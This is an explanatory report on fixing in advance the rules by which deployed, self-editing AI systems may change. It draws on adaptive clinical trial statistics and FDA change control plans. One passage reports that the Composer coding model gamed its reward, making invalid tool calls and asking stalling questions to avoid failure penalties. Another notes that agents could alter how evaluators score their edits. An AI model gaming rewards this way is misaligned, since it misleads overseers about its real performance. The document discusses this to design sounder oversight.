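# Fixing in advance how a deployed AI system may change itself

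## Why a system that changes needs rules set beforehand

A conventional safety test examines one version of a product, and people then use that version. Some AI systems change too often for this to work. Developers retrain some of them on data from their users, sometimes several times a day, and some AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by running code and calling other software) rewrite the instructions and code that control them. Because a test result applies only to the version tested, somebody or something has to decide whether each new version is good enough, and a long-running system may require hundreds of these decisions.

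One response is to write rules for those decisions before the first one comes up, and then follow them. The rules set out what may change, how to test each change and how much total risk of error to tolerate. Clinical trials that change course midway already follow rules of this kind. It is an open question whether such rules can maintain a guarantee about error or safety through many changes, when the system being tested may itself be writing the changes.

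### Locked, retrained and self-editing systems

A "locked" algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use, according to *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software. One example is IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, locked the complete system before their study began. They had also discussed the pass marks with the FDA beforehand. The program had to catch more than 85% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It passed, and the FDA authorised it. An editorial on the trial, *With an eye to AI and autonomous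 diagnosis*, explains that such programs learn from labelled images during development but, contrary to a common misconception, stop learning at some point. IDx-DR did no learning "on the job".

Composer, a model that writes code for users of the Cursor editor, keeps learning after it is deployed. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers then test the updated version for "significant regressions" and deploy it if the results look good.

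An agent can also change without any change to its weights. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that determine what the model sees and what it can do. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent proposes edits to its own harness and keeps those that pass validation. One such edit changed the instruction that opens every task. It replaced an instruction to find the smallest relevant piece of code to edit with one to work out which output file the task required and create a first version as early as possible.

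The FDA's definition of a locked system as one that gives the same result for the same input needs care when applied to agents like this. A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently even when nothing about it has changed. And a system with frozen weights is not locked if its prompts can change. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* has a more suitable definition, which requires that neither the parameters nor the configuration of a locked model can be updated.

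Retraining and self-editing follow the same loop. A proposer (a developer, an algorithm or the agent itself) produces a candidate version. A gate, the rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, compares it with some standard, often the incumbent, which is the version now in use. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent; if not, the old one stays. The next round starts from the resulting incumbent. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes the accepting step as Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ⊕ c, where Aₖ is the agent after k rounds and c is the modification. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes much the same cycle for medical software, with a monitoring stage that supplies data for the next round.

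The loop differs from a series of ordinary product tests because each decision affects later ones. If the gate compares candidates only with the current version, mistakenly accepting a worse version lowers the standard the next candidate must meet. When the agent writes its own edits, that worse version also writes the next proposal.

### Testing one change

Suppose the incumbent and a candidate attempt the same tasks. Most of the tasks don't show which is better, because both succeed or both fail. On the remaining ten, only the candidate succeeds on eight and only the incumbent succeeds on two. Should the gate accept the candidate?

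A hypothesis test is used to decide whether the data justify rejecting a claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the null is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. If the two are equally good, the candidate has an even chance of winning each of the ten contested tasks, and it would win eight or more 5.5% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true. The candidate would win nine or more only 1.1% of the time. A gate set at the customary 5% level therefore requires nine wins out of ten, and this candidate fails with eight.

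The 5% is a limit on false acceptances, which statisticians call Type I errors. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes it as a long-run probability, which is the reason for setting rules beforehand. The error probability is a property of the rule over many uses, not of any single verdict. A developer who sees eight wins and then decides that eight is enough, or that another ten tasks might settle it, has switched to a different rule with a higher error rate, which probably nobody has calculated.

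A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, so a gate also needs to be measured by its power, the probability that it accepts a candidate that meets the standard. Suppose a much better candidate wins 70% of contested tasks in the long run. With ten contested tasks, the 5% gate requires nine wins, which the candidate reaches only about 15% of the time. With a hundred, the gate requires 59 wins, which the candidate reaches about 99% of the time. Failing a small test is therefore weak evidence that a change is worthless. For this reason, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) records "rejected" and "inconclusive" separately, although the incumbent stays in place either way.

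The superiority standard used so far, which requires the candidate to be better, is often the wrong one. A change might make a system cheaper without affecting its accuracy, or improve one measure while slightly worsening another. A non-inferiority test sets a weaker standard. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse than the comparator by more than a stated margin, so rejecting it shows only that any loss is tolerably small. With a margin of two percentage points, a candidate whose true accuracy is one point lower meets the standard.

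Feng and colleagues accept an update to a diagnostic program if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one, so that a gain in sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program catches) cannot come with a large drop in specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Lonkar asks for more than bare superiority on the main measure, because a large enough test can detect an improvement too small to matter.

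### Twenty useless changes

If a proposer puts forward twenty candidates, none better than the incumbent, and the gate tests each one independently at the 5% level, the chance of correctly rejecting any one candidate is 0.95. The chance of correctly rejecting all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one useless change gets in, even though every test works as designed. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) works through this calculation for comparisons of twenty genes and finds that with a hundred tests the figure passes 99%.

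The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false acceptance in a whole sequence of tests. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Running twenty tests at 0.25% each brings the rate back to just under 5%. However, the correction also reduces power. With ten contested tasks, a candidate must win all ten to pass at the 0.25% level, so the good candidate from before, which wins 70% of the time, now has about a 3% chance of passing.

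A less strict quantity to control is the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted candidates that are false acceptances. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are real improvements, and that the gate has a 5% error level and 80% power. On average it accepts 16 of the real improvements and 4 of the 80 useless changes, so about a fifth of what it accepts is false. The family-wise error rate for the same run is about 98%. When every candidate is useless, as in the example of twenty, the two rates are equal because every acceptance is false.

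Which error rate to control depends on how much harm a false acceptance could do. Feng and colleagues regard family-wise control as needlessly strict if the aim is improvement on average and occasional drops are tolerable. That seems right for a system that recovers easily from a bad update. Their view is harder to defend where one bad update could do serious harm, because a rule that allows a fifth of acceptances to be false doesn't limit how bad any accepted update can be.

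Many self-improving agents use no statistical test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the usual rule as keeping a change if the score went up. In the ten-task example, six wins are enough. A useless candidate wins six or more tasks about 38% of the time, so an agent that tries twenty useless candidates will almost certainly accept at least one, and on average will accept between seven and eight. Nobody chose this 38% error rate, which results from noise in the scores.

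A bigger test blocks more harmful changes, but the system still keeps adopting changes that do nothing. A candidate that wins only 40% of contested tasks passes the rule about 17% of the time with ten tasks and less than 2% of the time with a hundred. The useless candidate's chance of coming out ahead rises to about 46% with a hundred contested tasks, because an exact tie becomes rarer.

All these figures assume fresh, independent tests. A self-improving agent often scores every candidate on the same small set of tasks, and its earlier scores influence what it tries next. ZayxShawn compares this to a researcher who tries many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever reaches significance. The 64% figure then no longer applies, and correcting only for the number of tests may not fix the problem.

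### What it means to set the rules in advance

Rules set beforehand can be weak or strong. Under the weakest, a developer fixes only the test a change must pass and lets the proposer suggest anything. Feng and colleagues study this case and allow even deliberately bad proposals. Under stronger rules, the developer also names the permitted changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the planned modifications and the method for validating them, and to assess their impact. Naming the changes limits what can go wrong, but it only suits a developer who knows roughly what the future changes will be, so it is a poor fit for an agent that invents its own edits.

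Whatever the scope, somebody has to specify what counts as evidence: the measures, the kinds and number of tasks, and the margins. Lonkar has the developer declare all of these before seeing any result. He also freezes the candidate before drawing its test sample, and treats the sample as used up once its results have influenced a revision.

The comparator also needs to be fixed in advance. Comparing each candidate with the incumbent encourages progress, but the incumbent changes with each update, so small permitted losses can add up to a large decline without any single test failing. Lonkar therefore uses two comparators: the candidate must beat the incumbent on a main objective and stay within a margin of a fixed reference version on the abilities that need protecting.

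It is easy to mistake a limit on error for each candidate for a limit on error over the whole run. ZayxShawn's proposed gate limits the probability of false acceptance for each candidate, but ZayxShawn acknowledges that it does not do so for the run. Lonkar sets one error budget for the entire sequence and divides it among the tests in advance. The count of tests continues after a rejection, a rollback or a change of strategy, because a proposer that could restart the count could give itself unlimited attempts.

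None of this holds if the party that wants a candidate accepted can also change the rules. This is a familiar conflict of interest for human developers. A self-editing agent can change the rules without anyone intending it, because an edit to a prompt or an output format may alter how the evaluator scores the work. Lonkar's design doesn't limit how widely the proposer can search, but it gives the proposer no control over the final test.

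### A statistical guarantee is not a safety guarantee

A developer who does all of this properly can state, for example, that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that falls short of the stated standard is at most 5%. This is a statistical guarantee about measured scores, usually averages, on a specified population of tasks. Controlling error rates, however carefully, does not provide a safety guarantee, which is a guarantee that the system will not cause a given kind of harm in use.

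Composer's training shows that a model can score well while behaving badly. The training originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The engineers caught both problems and changed the reward. But a gate that relied on the faulty reward could have accepted either habit as an improvement, even if the gate's error rate was exactly as stated.

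Lonkar states explicitly that the paper's theorem does not establish that the evaluator measures what people care about, that the test tasks resemble real use, or that the agent cannot do harm through actions nobody measured. Part of the remedy is to set conditions on which tools a candidate may use, which data it may reach, and which actions need a person's approval. A candidate that breaks any of these conditions fails, whatever its score. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) likewise calls for safeguards on an agent's privileges and consequential actions that are independent of the validation of its edits.

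Rules set beforehand matter most where a mistake cannot be undone. If a newly accepted version of the system turns out badly, the operator can restore the previous one within minutes, but that does not reverse payments the new version made or recover records it deleted.

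## How adaptive clinical trials fix their changes in advance

Some mistakes in clinical trials also cannot be undone, such as keeping patients on the worse of two treatments for a year. This gives researchers a strong ethical reason to stop or change a trial once the results are clear. But if they change it whenever they like as results come in, they can make a useless drug look effective. Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial while controlling the risk of that error.

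ICH is the council in which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards. Its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines an adaptive trial as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim analysis, which is analysis of the data gathered so far while the trial is still running. "Prospectively planned" means that the protocol, the trial's written plan, describes the possible changes before the trial starts. The definition excludes changes that a monitoring committee proposes because the interim results surprised it, and changes based entirely on news from outside the trial.

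### What a trial may change midway

The simplest change is to stop early, either because the drug clearly works or because the trial is unlikely to show that it does (stopping for futility). A trial can also enrol more patients than planned if interim data show that the original sample size was based on a bad guess, such as how many patients in the control group would recover. Some trials start with two doses and drop one. Others start open to anyone with the disease and continue with only the subgroup that seems to benefit. A trial can also assign a growing share of new patients to the treatment that is doing better.

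All of these changes can make chance variation look like evidence. If two doses are equally good, one will still look better at the interim analysis, and its result will exceed its true value by an average of 0.56 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result. Data from patients who enrol after the choice reduce this exaggeration but don't remove it. ICH points out that the exaggeration remains even when researchers choose the dose using an early measure that only predicts the main outcome. Enlarging a trial because of the effect seen at the interim analysis can also more than double the probability of a false positive if the final analysis doesn't account for the change.

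A statistician can correct for these effects only by knowing the rule that produced the change, because an error rate is a property of the rule, not of a single result. If a team with no written rule drops the low dose after seeing the results, nobody can tell from the trial's data whether different results would have led it to drop the high dose, keep both, or switch to a subgroup. With a written rule, a statistician can calculate or simulate the error rate before the first patient enrols.

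### Repeated looks

A one-sided test counts only results in a drug's favour. If a trial runs such a test at the 5% level on a drug that does nothing, and analyses the data only once, at the end, the chance of a false positive is 5%. If the researchers also test halfway through, and declare success if the p-value is below 0.05 at either analysis, the chance rises to 8%. With five evenly spaced analyses it is about 13%, and with ten it is about 17%. If the trial could go on forever with an analysis after every patient, the useless drug would be certain to pass eventually.

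The increase is smaller than for five independent tests, which would give 23%, because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks. A trial with an unremarkable result at one look will therefore probably have one at the next.

Stuart Pocock proposed a remedy in 1977: use the same threshold at every look, but make it strict enough that the total error comes back to 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different one in 1979. Their threshold is extremely strict at the first look and relaxes as data accumulate. For five evenly spaced looks and a one-sided total of 5%, the p-value has to fall below these thresholds:

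| Share of the data collected | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.00005 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.0028 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| Total chance of a false positive | about 13% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien-Fleming column comes from a formula for the minimum z-score at each look. The z-score is the observed effect divided by its standard error. At look k of K, it must reach C√(K/k), where C is a constant chosen to keep the total error at its intended level. For five looks, C is about 1.75, so the z-score must reach 3.91 at the first look and 1.75 at the last.

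Pocock's rule gives a very effective drug a better chance of stopping the trial early. But a drug that reaches the end of the trial with a p-value of 0.03 fails under Pocock's rule and passes under O'Brien and Fleming's. O'Brien and Fleming's rule looks better for most drug trials, because stopping early leaves fewer patients and a shorter follow-up from which to learn about side effects. ICH observes that rules for stopping early typically demand highly persuasive results. In some settings, such as trials of preventive vaccines, the need for safety data may rule out an early look at the results.

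In their original form, both rules require researchers to fix the number and spacing of the looks beforehand. This is a practical weakness because trials rarely run to schedule. Patients enrol faster or slower than expected, while the committee that reviews the data meets on dates its members chose months earlier.

### Spending the error probability

Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 by fixing in advance how fast a trial may use up its permitted false-positive probability, α (alpha), while leaving the dates of the looks open. Their alpha-spending function depends on t, the fraction of the planned information that the trial has collected. In many trials, t is the fraction of patients with results. In a trial that measures survival, it is the fraction of the expected deaths that have occurred. The function rises from zero at t = 0 to α at t = 1.

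At the first look, the statistician finds how much error the function allows at that value of t and sets the threshold so that a useless drug would have exactly that probability of crossing it. At the second look, the function allows a larger cumulative total. The statistician subtracts the error already used and sets a new threshold so that the probability of a useless drug crossing for the first time at this look equals the difference. The statistician repeats this step at every later look until t = 1, when the trial uses whatever error remains.

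Two spending functions are in common use, one modelled on each of the older rules:

O'Brien-Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z(α/2)/√t)

Pocock type: α*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. The variable exceeds z(α/2) with probability α/2, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

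Suppose a trial with a one-sided α of 0.05 looks at its data halfway through, so t = 0.5. For the O'Brien-Fleming type, z(0.025) is 1.96, and dividing it by √0.5, or 0.707, gives 2.77. Φ(2.77) is 0.9972, so the function allows an error of 2 − 2 × 0.9972, or about 0.0056, by that point. This is about a ninth of the trial's total permitted error. For the Pocock type, 1 + 1.718 × 0.5 is 1.859, and its natural logarithm is 0.620. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.031, which is more than three-fifths of the total.

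If a trial has only a halfway look and a final one, the O'Brien-Fleming type requires a p-value below 0.0056 halfway and below about 0.048 at the end, so the early look barely lowers the final threshold from 0.05. The Pocock type requires 0.031 halfway and about 0.030 at the end. Its final threshold can be higher than the 0.019 of error that remains unspent because many of the useless drugs that would have reached 0.030 at the end have already passed at the halfway look, and the procedure counts each trial's false positive only once.

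The O'Brien-Fleming formula can be derived from a random walk. For a useless drug, the z-score multiplied by √t moves like a random walk that starts at zero and has no drift. On this scale the O'Brien-Fleming threshold is a flat line at height c. Once the walk has touched the line, it is equally likely to finish above or below it. The chance of having touched the line by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above it at time t, which is 2 − 2Φ(c/√t). For this to equal α at the end of the trial, c has to be z(α/2). The doubling is why α/2 appears in the formula for a one-sided test. The formula assumes continuous watching, so with a few separate looks it only approximates the original rule. With two looks, the 1979 rule has a halfway threshold of 0.0088, while the formula gives 0.0056.

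The Pocock formula is a convenient curve with no such derivation. It rises from zero to α, since ln(e) = 1, and stays close to the α spent under Pocock's constant threshold.

### Why the schedule can move

Suppose the committee planned to meet at the halfway point but meets when 60% of the information is in. The O'Brien-Fleming type function allows 0.0114 at t = 0.6, so the trial sets its threshold using that figure instead of 0.0056. Or suppose the committee meets on time and later wants an unplanned look at 75%. The function allows a cumulative 0.0236 by then. The trial has already used 0.0056, so it has 0.018 for that look and 0.026 for the final analysis.

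The total stays at 5% in each case because a trial can produce its first false positive only once, so the chances of it happening at each look add up to the overall error rate. These chances are the amounts spent at each look, and they add up to α whether there are two looks or twenty. Each threshold can be set without knowing when later looks will take place.

There is one condition. The dates may depend on holidays, enrolment or the speed of the laboratory, but they may not depend on how the drug is doing. If the committee sees a result just short of the threshold and therefore arranges to look again next week, the calculation no longer holds exactly. (The e-process, a running measure of evidence that can be checked at any time, removes this condition.)

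Spending functions govern when a trial may stop. Changing the sample size requires another method, because the size of the second stage then depends on the results of the first. A common approach calculates a z-score for each stage separately and combines the two with weights fixed in advance. With equal weights, the combined score is (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The second stage consists of new patients. If the drug does nothing, their z-score is due to chance whether there are 100 of them or 300, so the combined score has the same distribution as if the sample size had not changed. This method is somewhat inefficient. If the first stage has 100 patients and the second grows from 100 to 300, the 300 together still count only as much as the first 100. Trials that drop a dose use a similar method, with a further correction because the researchers had more than one dose to choose from.

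### What regulators ask for

For a confirmatory trial (one meant to establish that a drug works), ICH wants the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, to specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of change, the expected rule for making it, and the statistical methods for both the interim and the final analysis. If the trial may select a dose or a population, the sponsor has to define every candidate in advance, including exactly which effect the trial will estimate for it. If the trial's size may change, the sponsor has to state a minimum and maximum. The changes should generally be few and simple. The sponsor should not rely on a confirmatory adaptive trial to make up for not having run proper trials to find a suitable range of doses.

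Still, a trial does not always have to follow its rule exactly. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the people running the trial depart from the rule for a good reason. In its example, a trial plans to keep whichever of two doses works better. At the interim analysis, the higher dose is only slightly more effective and has an unexpected safety problem, so keeping it would be unwise. With suitable methods, the trial can choose the lower dose and still control the error rate, provided that the protocol acknowledged the possibility of departing from the rule and outlined what might lead to it.

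Departing from a futility rule can be harmless. If the statistician sets the thresholds for success as though the trial would never stop for futility, then stopping can only reduce a useless drug's chances of passing. Ignoring the rule restores those chances but adds no new ones, so the error rate never exceeds 5%. Alternatively, the statistician can relax the thresholds to account for the futility rule. The trial then gains some power, but the rule becomes binding, because ignoring it pushes the error rate above 5%.

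ICH says the usual approach to error control is to limit the probability of a false positive within a trial to a level fixed in advance. The standard methods for trials without adaptations are often unsuitable for adaptive trials. They sometimes still work after researchers change the sample size without seeing which patients received which treatment, for example in a reasonably large trial that tests for superiority on a continuous measure such as blood pressure. In a non-inferiority trial with the same kind of measure, using the standard methods after such a change can raise the error rate.

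The guideline treats estimation as a separate requirement because a trial can control its error rate and still report an effect that is much too large. For example, if a drug's true effect gives an ordinary trial an 80% chance of success, a trial of the same size with a halfway look under the O'Brien-Fleming type function will stop at that look about 22% of the time. To stop there, the observed effect must be at least 44% larger than the true one, and among the trials that stop, it is on average about 77% larger. The conclusion that the drug works is correct in all of these trials, but a doctor who relies on the reported benefit will expect far too much. ICH therefore asks sponsors to evaluate the bias and variability of their estimates, to use adjusted methods where these exist, and generally to have little or no bias in the main estimate.

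The FDA's own 2019 guidance, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, is similar. It requires sponsors to plan changes in advance and to specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of adaptation, the method of analysis and the algorithm governing the decision. Sponsors must also control the chance of erroneous conclusions. They should plan and use methods for correcting biased estimates where such methods exist, and otherwise assess the extent of the bias and present the results with suitable caution.

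### The burden of justification

The ICH draft also requires a sponsor to justify using an adaptive design at all, and to compare it with alternatives, including non-adaptive designs. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) complains that the draft is "repetitive in demanding justification". It argues that fixed designs also carry risks, since a trial with no interim analysis may run to the end, using up patients' time and research money, before anyone learns that it should have stopped for futility. EFPIA suggests that in many cases the sponsor should have to justify *not* adapting.

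Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports a similar complaint from a group of pharmaceutical statisticians, that the effort of justifying an adaptive design "seems much higher". The group's example is the documentation of simulations for ordinary designs with early stopping. The objection is strongest for these designs, because statisticians have calculated their error rates directly for decades. It is weaker for a trial that might change its dose, population and size together, because simulation may be the only way to find out how often such a design goes wrong. ICH already makes some allowance for this difference in the draft, accepting that a carefully planned option to stop early may add "minimal uncertainty" and reserving its stronger warnings for complex designs. EFPIA's charge that the draft treats all adaptive designs as poorly understood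 is therefore somewhat overstated, although the draft does not reduce the paperwork for simpler designs.

EFPIA also criticises the draft as too loose. It objects to the repeated phrase "anticipated rule" and to a committee routinely deciding whether to apply the rule, because these leave it unclear whether a design is fully specified or only a range of options. Methods that tolerate departures from the rule may also have to be so conservative that the adaptive design loses the efficiency it was chosen for. A trial needs more evidence to support the same guarantee when its plan leaves more discretion to the people carrying it out.

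In 2020, the working group expected to finish the E20 guideline in 2023, according to slides by Dragalin (2020), but ICH didn't endorse the draft for consultation until June 2025. The FDA announced the US version that September in *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a notice labelled "Not for implementation". E20 was still a draft in mid-2026, since the only final guideline listed in Swissmedic's account of ICH's June assembly, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), is an annex on good clinical practice. The assembly met again on 17 and 18 November 2026. A brief item on GMP Publishing's trade news page *ICH* reports the adoption of a guideline on stability testing "among other things", but doesn't mention E20. Until ICH adopts a final version, existing regional guidance such as the FDA's 2019 document remains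 in force.

### Assumptions behind the method

The mathematics of alpha spending depends on features of a drug trial that its users seldom need to think about. One is that every look at the data tests the same null hypothesis, such as that the drug is no better than the control at preventing strokes. The 5% limit on the chance of a false positive applies to that hypothesis across all the looks. A trial that chooses between doses departs from this slightly, but the choice is from a short list that the sponsor wrote beforehand. The sponsor's next trial, of the same drug or another, starts with a new 5%.

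The trial is also finite. The fraction t has meaning only because the protocol states the total information the trial will collect. When t reaches 1, the permitted error has been used up, the researchers announce a result, and testing stops.

Throughout that time the treatment stays the same. The last patient to enrol takes the same compound as the first, at a dose the protocol defines, so the statistician can validly combine their results. If the manufacturer altered the pill halfway through, the final figure would average two different effects and might describe neither. Even without such a change, ICH wants sponsors to compare results from before and after an adaptation and to discuss any unexpected difference.

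Finally, the precautions in a trial only have to restrain people, because the drug cannot read or change the protocol. Companies, doctors and statisticians can influence it, and many of them would profit from a positive result, so sponsors have to put the rules in writing early and an independent committee normally handles the interim data.

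## Change plans authorised before deployment

A trial protocol covers one experiment, which usually ends before the drug goes on sale. The manufacturer of a diagnostic program that needs regular retraining has to plan for years of changes after the program goes on sale. In the United States, the FDA can authorise such a plan, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the product. The manufacturer may then make the changes listed in the plan without asking permission each time, as long as each change passes the plan's tests.

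### From discussion paper to law

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require a new submission, which is a heavy burden for software that could improve with every new batch of data.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which defined a locked algorithm, proposed that a manufacturer list the changes it expected to make ("pre-specifications") and write an "algorithm change protocol" for making and testing them. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the approval process would start again if the intended use changed.

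In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA published draft guidance on AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The final version hardly differed from the draft, and Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considers the broader title the most noteworthy revision. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The version that Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* covers the same topics, including what a plan contains and which changes still need a submission. The statute is binding, but the guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

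### What goes into a plan

The December 2024 text divides a plan into three parts. The first is the description of modifications. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each change, the manufacturer states the reason, how often it expects to make the change, and whether software or a person will install it. The manufacturer also states whether all users will get the same update or, for example, each hospital will get a version adapted to its own patients.

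The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients the device is for, and how experts will establish the correct diagnosis for each case. It also covers how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people developing the model.
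- Retraining covers which parts of the software may change and what triggers the process, such as a certain quantity of new data or signs that the data have drifted.
- Performance evaluation covers the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer compares the candidate with both the original device and the latest version, and checks that the change has not damaged anything it was supposed to leave alone.
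- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them about it, and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also suggests considering criteria for returning to an earlier version.

The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

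This resembles the protocol for an adaptive trial, in which the sponsor also lists the possible changes and the rules for making them. But ICH asks sponsors to limit the chance of a false positive across the whole trial, while the FDA asks device manufacturers for statistical tests of each modification and sets no limit on the total error over the life of a plan. A plan that allows retraining every three months could lead to twenty tests in five years. If each one tests for superiority at the 5% level and none of the retrained versions is really better, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 64%, as calculated earlier. Feng and colleagues' approval policies are one attempt to control such errors.

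### Changes that fall outside

A plan may cover retraining on new data of the same type, support for new scanner models, better performance in a subgroup of the patients the device already serves, and limited new inputs, such as the patient's age. It cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to the indications for use (the condition and patients the device is for) would be too hard to assess in advance, although it allows exceptions.

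A change can fall outside an authorised plan because the plan doesn't mention it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The engineers notice that the new version can also predict instability. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

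A permitted change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, the plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer therefore needs a new submission, even though the plan lists retraining.

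A manufacturer can make minor changes without a plan or a submission, but it has to document them. If the device needs premarket approval (the FDA's strictest route to market), the manufacturer also has to include the changes in its periodic reports to the agency.

### Updates without a person in the loop

The guidance covers devices that update themselves, a process the FDA calls "continuous learning", but the agency promises only to consider plans for them, based on the device's risks and the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates and recommends that they discuss these plans with the agency before applying.

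Few if any medical devices seem to work this way in practice. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock their products after authorisation and test any later change under controlled conditions.

If an agent invents its own edits, a plan that sets boundaries would be more useful than one that lists specific changes. The plan could, for instance, let the agent edit its prompts but not its permissions, and could require the same tests for every edit. The FDA would still have to decide whether a class of edits is specific enough to authorise.

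An automatic system may also use one AI model to judge another. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating a language model used as a judge. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency asks how to evaluate a "machine-based supervisory agent", but doesn't specify what evidence should support a change that such a judge selects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers evaluate these changes clinically, without relying on the judge.

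### Failed tests and amended plans

If a candidate misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. However, it may repeat the test if it investigates the failure and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the specifics of the plan. The FDA presumably has in mind problems such as corrupted files, for which repeating the test is reasonable. But the manufacturer investigates after seeing a result it didn't want. If it always found a reason to repeat a failed test once, on fresh data, a useless update would have a 9.75% chance of passing instead of 5%. Lonkar's design for AI agents is stricter, since every further attempt uses up part of a fixed error budget.

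Amending the plan itself is slower because the FDA expects that most amendments could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer must submit the new plan for review as part of a submission for the device. The agency asks for a summary of the differences and, where practicable, a copy with tracked changes, and it focuses its review on what is new. A shorter type of submission may be enough if there are well-established methods for evaluating the amendment. The authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number, so there is a record of which rules apply.

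If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally become "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The FDA can then go to court to have the device seized or its sale stopped.

The FDA may not find out quickly, though. In a drug trial, an independent committee normally handles the interim results. Under a change plan, the company that wants the update also tests it, decides whether it passed, and keeps the records. If the company later applies to change something else, the FDA wants a summary of the earlier updates but doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. Slow decline is especially hard to spot from outside. *AEGIS* points out that gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so it doesn't show up in the FDA's adverse event database.

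The law stops unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for other products. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they have to compare the new device with the version of the older one that existed before any changes under the plan. They can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

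### A worked example: feeding tubes

One of the FDA's examples is a program that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. It moves images that seem to show a misplaced tube up the radiologist's queue. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model on new images to increase its sensitivity, and may add support for more X-ray machines.

The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original program catches 80% of misplaced tubes. The plan might accept a retrained version only if the test shows, at the 5% level, that its sensitivity is above 80%. It might also require specificity to be no more than two percentage points below the original's. With 400 test images of misplaced tubes, the retrained version would have to catch at least 334, or 83.5%. A version with a true sensitivity of 88% would almost certainly reach that number, but one with 82% would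 reach it only about a quarter of the time.

If the candidate meets both criteria, the manufacturer updates the labelling, documents the change, tells users about it, and releases the new version. The manufacturer can add support for another X-ray machine in the same way after showing that the program performs equally well on that machine's images.

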